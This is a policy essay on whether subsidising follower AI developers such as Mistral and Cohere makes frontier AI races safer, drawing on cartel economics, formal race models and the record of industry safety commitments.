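Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed a wide range of studies of actual cartels. The cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year, while others lasted five to ten years and a few lasted decades. Connor (2011) reported a median of 57 months and a mean of 82 months in his own data. Again, a minority of long-lived cartels raised the mean.

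In their survey of cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found no simple relationship between an industry's concentration and the success of its cartels. Cheating ended some cartels, but more often the problem was new competitors, or changes in the market that made the old terms unacceptable to some members.

This has at least two possible explanations. Where there are only two or three firms, they may keep prices high without a formal cartel, so the groups that find it easiest to coordinate never enter the data. Large groups may also form cartels only when they have unusually good ways of policing them. Connor's figures fit the second explanation. Cartels with no known third-party support had a median of 4 members, while those with it had a median of 11. This suggests that a third party can hold a larger group together, or that larger groups know they need one.

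Researchers also learn mostly about cartels that someone exposed. Stigler suspected that collapsed cartels were easier to find than successful ones, which would make cartels look more fragile than they are.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) looked more closely at what makes international cartels last. Cartels were much less likely to break up if they had a compensation scheme, a plan made in advance for handling changes in demand. Cartels that punished suspected cheating were more likely to collapse. In theory, the threat of punishment holds an agreement together, but a cartel that has to carry out the threat is already struggling to keep its members in line.

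An AI agreement could include a similar plan for new developers that approach the frontier. It might state the capability level at which the limits would apply to them and what they would receive in return, such as access to the leaders' safety methods. Agreeing on these terms in advance would settle the dispute that an exemption for followers only postpones.

Levenstein and Suslow also found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not. This is some evidence that patience matters, and it makes the effect of subsidies harder to predict. A developer that is about to run out of money has little reason to care about an agreement's benefits in three years. State funding could make it more patient, but pressure from a minister who needs a success before the next election could have the opposite effect.

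An agreement can survive one impatient member. Ivaldi and colleagues work through a case with two patient firms and one impatient one. If the patient firms have a discount factor of 0.8, each will keep to the agreement for a fifth of the profit. That leaves three fifths for the impatient firm, which will then comply with a discount factor as low as 0.4, whereas an equal split would require 0.67. AI leaders could similarly let a follower partly catch up in return for signing, but they would lose some of the lead that gives them time for safety work.

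### Unequal firms and the effect of catching up

The firms discussed so far have mostly been identical, but real firms differ. Garrod and Olczak describe a clear consensus among theorists that differences between firms make collusion harder. Subsidising a mid-tier developer could therefore help an agreement by making its members more equal, even if it also adds a member.

The best-known analysis is by Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, which first appeared in 2002. In their model, firms compete on price but can produce only a limited amount. The largest firm is the hardest to restrain. It can take the most customers by cheating, and its rivals may be too small to take them back in a price war. If the smaller firms together can't supply the whole market, the critical discount factor is

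largest firm's capacity / total capacity.

Once they can supply it, the threshold becomes 1 minus market size divided by total capacity. In both formulas, capacity beyond the size of the market doesn't count. The table applies the formulas to a market that buys 90 units.

| Capacities | Number of firms | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 60, 50, 20 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 60, 20, 20, 20 | 4 | 0.50 |
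| 60, 60, 60 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 4 | 0.63 |

Strengthening one of the weak firms or adding a weak fourth firm makes the agreement easier to keep, because the others can then punish the largest firm if it cheats. But once the firms are strong enough to punish cheating, more capacity only increases the temptation to cheat. Four strong firms need a higher discount factor to keep the agreement than the original three unequal firms did.

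A merger in the French bottled-water market shows how large the effect can be. Before Nestlé bought Perrier in 1992, Perrier alone could have supplied the whole market, while Nestlé and its rival BSN could each have supplied about 34 percent. The formula gives a threshold of about 0.60. If Nestlé had kept all of Perrier, two firms would have remained instead of three, but the threshold would have risen to about 0.75, because only BSN would have been left to retaliate if the merged firm broke an agreement. Regulators instead had Nestlé sell brands and capacity to a third company. Compte and colleagues warn that such remedies can make collusion easier by making the competitors more alike.

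Fonseca and Normann (2008) ran an experiment that separated the effect of the number of firms from the effect of inequality between them. When the level of inequality was similar, prices were higher with two firms than with three. When a merger both removed a firm and made the rest unequal, prices still rose, but not significantly. Inequality seems to have offset part of the effect of having fewer firms.

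For AI, the counterpart of spare capacity would be a follower's ability to punish a leader for breaking its word, for example by taking its customers or overtaking it. Neither Mistral nor Cohere could do much to punish OpenAI today. A subsidy that gave them that ability might make OpenAI's promises more credible. But a leader with only weak rivals can slow down without any agreement, so strengthening those rivals might also create the need for one.

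A follower's temptation to break an agreement also matters. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, this temptation was greatest when the follower was just close enough to win by cheating, and smaller when it was far behind or level with the leader. Madio, in *Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm*, similarly finds that a small firm that can't expand has little incentive to break an agreement, and that larger firms may do well to leave such a firm out. A subsidy would therefore be most likely to undermine an agreement if it brought a follower close to the frontier but not level with it.

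### Where the comparison with cartels fails

A cartel overcharges its customers, while a safety agreement is meant to protect people outside it. Customers therefore try to break cartels, for example by combining their orders into a few contracts large enough to tempt members to cheat. Competition authorities also fine the members, and Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels became more likely to collapse after 1995, when the authorities stepped up enforcement. A safety agreement with legal approval could operate openly, with public inspectors and penalties set by law. In that respect, it should be easier to sustain than a cartel of the same size.

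But a cartel's members keep the profits, whereas most of the benefit of a safety agreement goes to people outside it. A laboratory that spends a year on safety work bears the whole cost and receives only a small part of the benefit. Its reward for complying may be smaller than a cartel member's, which makes Barrett's treaties a closer comparison than cartels. Customers may also favour a laboratory that breaks the agreement, since many would welcome a better model sooner.

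Cheating on safety is probably harder to detect than a secret price cut. A discount only attracts customers who know about it, and any of them might tell a competitor. Stigler calculates that if each customer has a 1 percent chance of revealing a discount, offering it to 100 customers gives a 63 percent chance that a rival hears of it. A developer can train a model and use it for its own research without telling any customers. Its employees would know, though, and by the same arithmetic a secret shared by 100 of them could be hard to keep. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore give a safety agreement some of the detection that a cartel gets from customers who talk.

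The parties would also find it harder to say what counts as cheating. Stigler thought collusion was least feasible where there was no clear best policy to agree on, and gave "directions of research" as an example. A price is a single number that everyone understands, but two laboratories can disagree in good faith about whether an experiment improves safety or capability, and each new member adds another opinion.

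Perhaps the most serious difference is that a breach may have permanent effects. Firms can raise their prices again after a price war, but a developer can't easily unlearn a method that it discovered by cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues discuss a similar problem with factories, where rivals can't undo the excess capacity that a firm has secretly built. They report an analysis of the paper industry which found no scope for collusion if factories last for ever and demand stays constant. Growing demand makes collusion easier to sustain, because rivals can still retaliate when the next round of factories is due. AI developers could similarly respond in the next generation of models, unless the breach had already decided the race.

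Firms usually respond to a broken price agreement by cutting their own prices, which benefits customers, but developers would respond to a broken pacing agreement by racing, which brings the risks the agreement was supposed to prevent. A developer that takes those risks seriously may hesitate to retaliate, and a rival that expects it to hesitate has less reason to comply. Penalties that don't involve racing, such as fines or the loss of access to chips, would be more believable, but they depend on governments, including those that own shares in the company they would have to punish.

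## What race models say about subsidising leaders and followers

Without a safety agreement, each developer decides for itself how careful to be. Economists and political scientists study that decision with race models, in which rivals compete to be first and can go faster by being less safe. In most of these models, a closer rival or an extra one makes the race more dangerous, but there are exceptions that depend on who receives a subsidy and how large it is.

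All the models assume a trade-off between safety and performance, either because resources spent on capability leave a system less safe or because safety work slows capability gains. Without this trade-off, developers would have no reason to cut corners on safety.

### How a closer rival changes the leader's choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

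A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If one team builds a working AI, the others each get 1 − e, where e measures enmity. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. To win instead, it has to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it then gets 1 with about that probability. It prefers to let the leader win if

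s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. The larger its lead, the safer it can be, much as Amodei's lead limit would predict.

For example, suppose three developers have capabilities of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3, with e set to 1. The leader is 0.6 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. A subsidy that raises the third developer from 0.3 to 0.8 doesn't change this risk, because that developer is still third. Raising it to 1.3 instead cuts the lead to 0.2 and doubles the chance of disaster to 80 percent.

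The result is less alarming if the subsidised developer is in a friendly country. Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but the same reasoning works if enmity varies. If the newcomer at 1.3 has an enmity of only 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the newcomer's enmity is below a third, the subsidy does no harm, because the more hostile developer at 0.9 still limits the leader's safety more. France and Canada would presumably mind an American victory less than China would, though their companies might mind it just as much.

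### An extra team and more information

The number of teams also matters when nobody knows in advance who will be ahead. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

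An extra team makes each team less likely to win, so each has less to lose by taking risks. Information about capabilities adds to the danger because teams that have low capability, or a rival close behind, learn that they need to cut corners on safety.

The extra team can also reduce the danger. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. This effect is the stronger one when capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ at 10 instead of 2, adding a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.7 percent.

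Public test scores make AI more like the case in the bottom row of the table, where an extra team always increases the risk. But laboratories keep some of their best models private, so their rivals have to guess in part at what they can do.

The finding about information depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption in a model of two states, where the better performer is more likely to win but the other can win by luck. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. On balance, public information is safer than private information unless even a small lead is nearly certain to decide the race.

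A government could therefore do harm by exaggerating what its subsidy will achieve. Emery-Xu and his co-authors recall that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, favoured speed over safety because of uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Similarly, a leading laboratory might rush to stay ahead of a national champion that was never going to catch up. If the champion is far behind, honest test results would reduce that risk.

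Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster. The winner's precautions then protect it less, so it has less reason to take them. A subsidised follower that publishes powerful models could have this effect even if it had no chance of winning.

### Why more firms spend more on speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, whereas developers in the models so far give up safety to improve their chances but have no budget to divide. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to build AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

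When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This is partly because extra spending on speed raises a firm's chance of winning by more when it has more rivals. For example, if a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, then with two equal firms, spending 1 percent more on speed raises a firm's chance by about 0.5 percent. With four firms the increase is 0.75 percent, and with ten it is 0.9 percent, because the firm's own spending makes up less of the total. If only the winner's AGI can cause a catastrophe, the value of safety spending to a firm that wins doesn't change with the number of rivals, so speed becomes a better use of money relative to safety as the number of firms grows.

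Firms keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe affects firms "whether they're in the market or not".

Suppose a firm values winning the race safely at 100 and a catastrophe at −200, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. A firm deciding for the whole industry would not build AGI, because the expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. But if three other firms are racing anyway, a firm that stays out still faces the risk of catastrophe and can expect −0.4 × 200 = −80. If it joins and has a one in four chance of winning, it can expect 0.25 × 60 − 80 = −65, so joining is better, even though all four firms would prefer that nobody raced.

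The expected loss of 80 is the same whether or not the firm joins, so making the catastrophe ten times worse wouldn't change its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about when rivals deploy AGI. The shared risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision, so a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone.

The firm's decision to join depends on its belief that joining adds little risk. In the example, it would stay out if joining raised the chance of catastrophe by more than about 7 percentage points. A government that funds a national developer because it expects others to build AGI anyway relies on the same belief, and if many governments do this, the added risk could become substantial.

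### When more money makes firms safer

A catch-up subsidy can add a firm or give an existing firm more resources, and these have different effects in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic when the number of firms is below the critical number, and more likely when it is above.

A plausible reason is that a firm with few rivals expects to gain from AGI, so it has something to protect and can use extra money to improve safety as well as speed. In a crowded race, a firm is mainly trying to stop others from winning, and extra money helps it do that. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

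Canada's investment could fit that description if Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha goes ahead, since one better-funded developer would replace two. But the combined company would still compete with American and Chinese laboratories. The effect of more money on its safety depends on whether the whole industry is above or below the critical number, which nobody has estimated for real companies.

### A safety-first public project

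Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, a government project designed to put safety before speed would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private rivals to be more careful.

Another of their results helps explain the second effect. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, because they are under less pressure. Losing to a careful project is also less frightening than losing to a careless one, so a private firm might accept a higher chance of losing in return for a safer product.

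This gives some theoretical support to the hope that a more careful newcomer would make the leaders safer, if the leaders believed its commitment and thought it might win.

Few subsidised developers meet both conditions. Cohere and Mistral are trying to catch up rather than slow down. Switzerland is pursuing a model similar to the proposed public project, according to UChicago Harris, and its public model, Apertus, serves public aims. But Apertus is so far from the frontier that OpenAI has no reason to think it might win. A government that funded a project well enough to win would also have to resist pressure to speed it up once it came close.

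### Two rivals as the worst case

A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. In its model, developers choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The least careful developer determines whether that happens.

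Any developer that is more careful than another gains by loosening its restrictions, because it becomes more competitive without increasing the shared risk. All developers therefore end up equally careless, at a level that depends only on the one that most wants to win. If a small technical advantage is likely to decide the contest, that level can be extremely dangerous even when every developer fears a catastrophe much more than it values winning.

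A single developer would be safer than two, but additional rivals beyond two make the others less reckless. With many rivals, a slightly more powerful product is less likely to change who wins. Write N for the number of developers and π for the value of winning relative to the cost of a catastrophe. When each developer's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, they can stay at a given level of restriction only if loosening it by 1 percent would reduce the chance of survival by at least

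(N − 1)π/(N(N + π)) percent.

A lower figure means a smaller danger is enough to hold developers back. If the benefit of winning is half as large as the harm from a catastrophe, the figure falls from 0.10 with two developers to 0.08 with four. If the benefit is ten times as large as the harm, the same increase in developers raises the figure from 0.42 to 0.54. Going from two developers to three helps only if the benefit of winning is smaller than the harm from a catastrophe.

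The two models differ mainly in what developers gain from being careful. In the simple calculation about speed, a firm's safety work benefits it only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals. In Polborn's model, a careless developer can destroy everyone even if it would have lost the race, so restraint protects each developer whatever its chance of winning.

Polborn's result is not very reassuring about subsidies to mid-tier developers. The race already has well over two competitors, including four large American laboratories and several Chinese ones. A subsidy would make the race more dangerous if it created a developer that wanted to win more than any existing one, perhaps because its government treated second place as a national failure. A careful newcomer would only be less likely to win, and would not make the others careful, as some hope a public project would.

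### Which developer to subsidise

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies subsidies directly. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a subsidy lowers the price it pays for computing power.

Let X be the amount of computing a developer uses for safety and Y the amount it uses for performance. Its performance is p = B·Y^β, and the odds that it does not cause a disaster are

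s = A·X^α·p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance. A 1 percent increase in X raises the odds of safety by α percent, and a 1 percent increase in Y raises performance by β percent. The most important number is θ, the strength of the trade-off between safety and performance. A 1 percent improvement in performance lowers the odds of safety by θ percent.

If all developers are identical and all receive the subsidy, it reduces safety when

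θ > α/β

and increases safety when θ is below α/β. In words, cheaper computing is dangerous if it improves performance faster than safety work can keep up.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. A developer starts with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, then doubles its computing for both purposes. If θ is 1.5, the chance of disaster rises to 11.7 percent, and if θ is 0.5, it falls to 8.5 percent. Developers would also change how they split their computing between the two purposes, but the dividing line would stay the same.

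Nobody knows θ for frontier AI. It could be low, or even negative, where customers insist on safety. Jensen and his co-authors give the example of self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that performed well but crashed. They also cite experiments in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew. But it may be much harder to protect against hackers, or against a model escaping its developer's control, than to make a model polite.

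When developers differ, it matters who gets the subsidy. In one comparison, the follower is half as productive as the leader at improving performance, and whichever developer receives the subsidy pays half the normal price. In another, the developers have different beliefs about how hard safety is to achieve.

| Situation | Safer use of a moderate subsidy |
|---|---|
| Weak trade-off, and any developer can cause a disaster | The follower rather than the leader |
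| Fairly strong trade-off | The leader |
| Very strong trade-off | Nobody |
| One developer takes safety much more seriously, and only the winner can cause a disaster | The more careful developer |
| One developer takes safety only somewhat more seriously | Unclear; helping the more careful one can reduce safety |

When the trade-off is weak, both developers are willing to invest in safety. Subsidising the leader would put the follower under more pressure to cut corners, so it is better to subsidise the follower. When the trade-off is strong, neither wants to spend much on safety, and the leader will slow down only if it has a comfortable advantage. Helping the follower catch up would therefore make the leader spend even less on safety. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off is probably more likely, which counts against most catch-up subsidies.

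The advice to subsidise the more careful developer applies when that developer believes safety is difficult and its rival wrongly thinks it is trivial. But if the more careful developer is instead the one that fears a disaster more, it is often better to subsidise its rival. The careful developer won't give up much safety to compete, whereas the rival might spend some of the subsidy on safety. If every developer can cause a disaster, even a very large difference in attitude doesn't guarantee that the careful one is the right choice.

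### One very large subsidy

In the model of Jensen and his co-authors, a small subsidy to one developer can reduce safety, but a large enough subsidy to that developer makes disaster very unlikely. The other developers eventually have almost no chance of winning and stop competing seriously, so the subsidised developer can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap computing for safety.

This assumes that the developer wants performance only to win. If it also wanted better AI sooner for other reasons, it might keep rushing even without rivals. The model also assumes that the government can put every rival out of contention. Canada's C$1.6 billion could not do that, and even the estimated $500 billion for a joint effort by allied democracies might only add another serious competitor to the race. A government that raised its spending gradually could make the race more dangerous for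 years before further spending began to make it safer.

The form of the subsidy also matters. Jensen and his co-authors assume that developers can buy as much computing as they want, so only a lower price changes their behaviour. India's discounted computing fits that assumption well. A government purchase of shares would have no effect in the model, because it leaves the price of each extra chip unchanged. But Cohere is probably short of money, so its situation is better described by the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, in which resources are limited.

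### Followers that gamble

A follower can also be more dangerous while it is behind than after it has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rivals that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a rival can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The race ends when one of them succeeds or causes a disaster. A disaster lowers each rival's payoff by 1, and losing lowers the loser's payoff by e, which again measures enmity and is less than 1.

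Suppose a follower expects to lose if it waits. It could instead use its most powerful system at once, with a 39 percent chance of winning, an 11 percent chance of disaster and a 50 percent chance that nothing happens and the leader wins. Let e be how bad the follower thinks a win by the leader would be, on a scale where its own win is 0 and a disaster is 1. The expected harm is e if it waits and 0.11 + 0.5e if it gambles, so it gambles if e is above 0.22. A follower in a country friendly to the leader might wait, while a bitter rival would take the risk.

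If the bitter rival caught up, it could build an equally powerful system and better understand how to use it safely. In one example, holding back in this way cuts the risk of disaster from 11 percent to 1 percent per attempt. The rival would also have a fair chance of winning without a gamble, so closing the gap makes the race safer in this case.

If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too weak to win by taking risks, closing the gap increases risk instead. The follower waits while it is behind, but once it catches up, both rivals start using risky systems, though cautiously. If enmity is very low, both wait until the technology is safe, so the gap makes no difference.

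A hostile follower that is very far behind has little to gain from cutting corners on safety. A subsidy that brings it partway to the frontier may give it a chance to win by cutting corners, without giving it the knowledge to compete safely. In this model, the follower is therefore most dangerous when it is an intermediate distance behind, as was also true of a follower tempted to break an agreement.

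Stafford and colleagues find that when two great powers are hostile to each other, other countries could in some situations make the world safer by helping the follower catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. They warn against using this as a general rule and think it may be better to reduce enmity. Their model is more relevant to American and Chinese laboratories than to Mistral, since France is unlikely to regard an American lead as a catastrophe. But the enmity parameter, e, can also represent desperation, and a company that would go bankrupt if it lost might gamble regardless of how its government felt about the other country.

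The model also suggests that subsidising safety research could increase the danger. If a technology becomes somewhat safer but remains dangerous, rivals may start to use it when they would otherwise have waited. In an example with fairly low enmity, both rivals hold back if the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, and always use it if the risk is below about 17 percent. Safety research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore increase the overall danger, but research that lowered it to 2 percent would probably reduce it.

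*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower gives up the race. Payments alone wouldn't work, because the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to fear competition. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the follower can still credibly threaten to rejoin the race. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A subsidy could bring a distant follower close enough for the leader to offer such a bargain, but a larger subsidy could bring it so close that it would rather race.

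### Waiting for someone else to go first

Developers don't always want to be first, because they can learn from a rival's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system early or test it privately and release it later. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, but an early release shows both firms whether the technology is safe.

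If being first brings a large advantage, both firms may release too soon. If private tests are unreliable, each may instead wait for the other to take the risk. A firm may also release early only because it expects the other to, even though both could have waited.

Early releases are more likely when the two systems resemble each other. A head start is worth most if the rival's system also turns out to be safe, since a rival with an unsafe system would have to leave the market anyway. If each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 64 percent when their risks are independent and 80 percent when they share all their flaws. A subsidised developer that copies the leaders' methods might therefore put more pressure on them than one that develops its own. South Korea's requirement to train from scratch could help a little, though South Korean developers still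 use widely known methods.

Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system, so their analysis doesn't fit a follower that releases open-weight models.

### How the models compare

The table shows how an extra rival or a smaller gap affects the risk of disaster. A dash means the effect is not among the model's main results.

| Model | One more rival | Smaller gap between leader and follower |
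|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually raises risk; can lower it if capabilities are private | Raises risk if rivals know each other's capabilities |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | — | Raises risk if rivals learn that they are close |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Raises risk; a cautious public project can lower it | — |
| Polborn | Lowers risk beyond two rivals if winning is worth less than a catastrophe costs | — |
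| Jensen and colleagues | — | Raises risk if the trade-off is strong; can lower it if the trade-off is weak |
| Stafford and colleagues | Depends on enmity and on how far behind the others are | Lowers risk if the follower is hostile and capable; otherwise raises it or has no effect |

To apply these results to Mistral or Cohere, a government would need to know at least how strongly performance conflicts with safety, how much a small lead matters, and whether a developer that loses the race can still cause a catastrophe. A losing developer's model can clearly cause one through ordinary misuse, but it can cause one by escaping human control only if last year's best systems were already capable of doing so.

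None of these models uses numbers estimated from data on AI companies. Jensen and his co-authors based the general form of their equations on experiments on how AI improves with more computing, but chose the values of θ, α and β themselves. They checked their claims by computer for many sets of values instead of proving them. No developer in their model can enter or leave the race.

Researchers may be able to estimate some of the missing numbers. Laboratories could roughly estimate θ by measuring how much extra computing it takes to keep a more capable model as safe as its predecessor. It would be harder to measure how much a laboratory reduces its safety work when a competitor gets closer, because laboratories rarely publish their safety budgets and many other things change at the same time.

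## Which developers have accepted safety commitments

The race models describe developers that make no agreements with one another, but real developers have made several safety commitments since 2024. Their record is some evidence of whether subsidised followers are harder to bring into such agreements. Mistral and Cohere both signed a European code of practice and the promises made at a summit in Seoul, though Mistral has not kept its main Seoul promise. Neither took part in the two American initiatives of September 2026, in which the heads of the leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace and then signed an accord at the White House.

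### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Besides the large American companies, the UK government's list of signatories included several followers, such as Cohere, Beijing-based Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. By February 2025, Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, had also joined, according to MLex (2025).

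The companies made three main promises, according to the law firm Freshfields:

- to publish a safety framework explaining how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models
- to state in it the thresholds at which they would consider those risks intolerable
- not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

The companies were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each chose its own, and nobody could inspect or penalise the companies.

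*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, shows that 12 of the 20 companies published a framework and six did not. Of the other two, IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework that covers only AI that runs on devices.

The four leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all published a safety framework. So did Amazon, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, none of which is using a government subsidy to catch up. Inflection, another private American company, did not. Of the six signatories with a state owner, state investors or other state support for their models, Cohere, Naver and G42 of Abu Dhabi published frameworks, while Mistral, Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute did not. MiniMax and 01.AI, whose state support is unclear, also did not.

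Excluding unclear and partial cases, nine of the ten developers without state backing published a framework, compared with three of the six with it. If state backing made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The grouping is also rough, because Cohere signed more than two years before Canada announced its investment, and Naver took part in South Korea's subsidised competition for only a few months.

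Nationality predicts whether a signatory published a safety framework at least as well as state support does. Nine of the eleven American signatories published one, and none of the three Chinese signatories did. Distance from the frontier may matter too, since a developer whose models can't help anyone build a weapon has little reason to plan for models that can. That justification is now weaker for Mistral, whose newest model scores well on tests of cyberattack skills.

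### How the leaders changed their promises

The leading developers have retreated from the promise to stop that they made in the Seoul commitments, which was harder to keep than the promise to publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to early June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The index found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of a threshold to a decision about release.

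Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since supported a pause in principle, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on the same verifiable terms. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's version, in which the company expects to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier" verifiably do the same.

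This change makes subsidised followers more important. A new rival gave Anthropic no excuse under the Seoul promise to continue with a model it considered too dangerous. Under a conditional promise, any additional developer that reaches the frontier can release the others from their promise by refusing to pause. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to pause, the chance that all agree is 59 percent with five developers and 53 percent with six. The companies could avoid this problem by loosening the condition, for example by requiring only most developers to pause.

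Competition with one another and with Chinese developers is enough to explain why the leading developers retreated from their safety commitments. Subsidies to Mistral or Cohere are an unlikely cause, since both companies were well behind at the time.

The institute's grades also give a mixed picture of leaders and followers. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

- Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01.
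- Meta scored 1.32.
- Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87.
- xAI scored 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33.

Mistral came last, but xAI, which has one of the largest private budgets in the industry, scored below two Chinese followers, Z.ai and Alibaba. The reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' grades largely to regulation in China rather than to the companies' own initiative. Binding rules at home may still make a state-backed follower behave more safely than a leader that faces few rules.

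The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. It also relied mainly on public documents and a survey that Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer, so secretive companies may have scored worse than their practices deserve. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral argued that the method penalises open models, which let business customers add the safety controls they need. That argument is reasonable for a customer such as a bank, but it doesn't address users who want to remove the safety controls.

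Some followers have also gone further than the leaders. In October 2025 the chief executive of Z.ai signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed. Signing was a small sacrifice for Z.ai, since a ban would first constrain the companies closest to superintelligence. DeepSeek and Alibaba never joined the Seoul commitments, but a Carnegie article linked by METR describes similar promises among Chinese companies.

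### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with a binding law, the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the code, while other developers must demonstrate it another way. Signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. A developer gains less by staying out of the code than it would by staying out of a purely voluntary agreement, because the law applies to it either way.

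The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. Those companies have to report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and send updates every four weeks until they resolve it. They also have to give regulators the principles a model is meant to follow and its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour.

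Euronews reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code in August 2025. The Commission's page lists 21 that accepted all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list also includes Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which are all followers with state support. No Chinese company signed, and Meta refused to, arguing that the code would restrict innovation. TechInformed reported that xAI accepted only the safety chapter and accused the EU of "overreach" in the rest.

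Meta was the only large Western developer to refuse the code entirely, and it had far more money than it needed to build its own models. The code is therefore a counterexample to the idea that followers are the main obstacle to a shared standard. However, Mistral and Cohere had good reasons to sign. Mistral is based in the EU and sells to governments there, so it had little to gain from defying the regulator.

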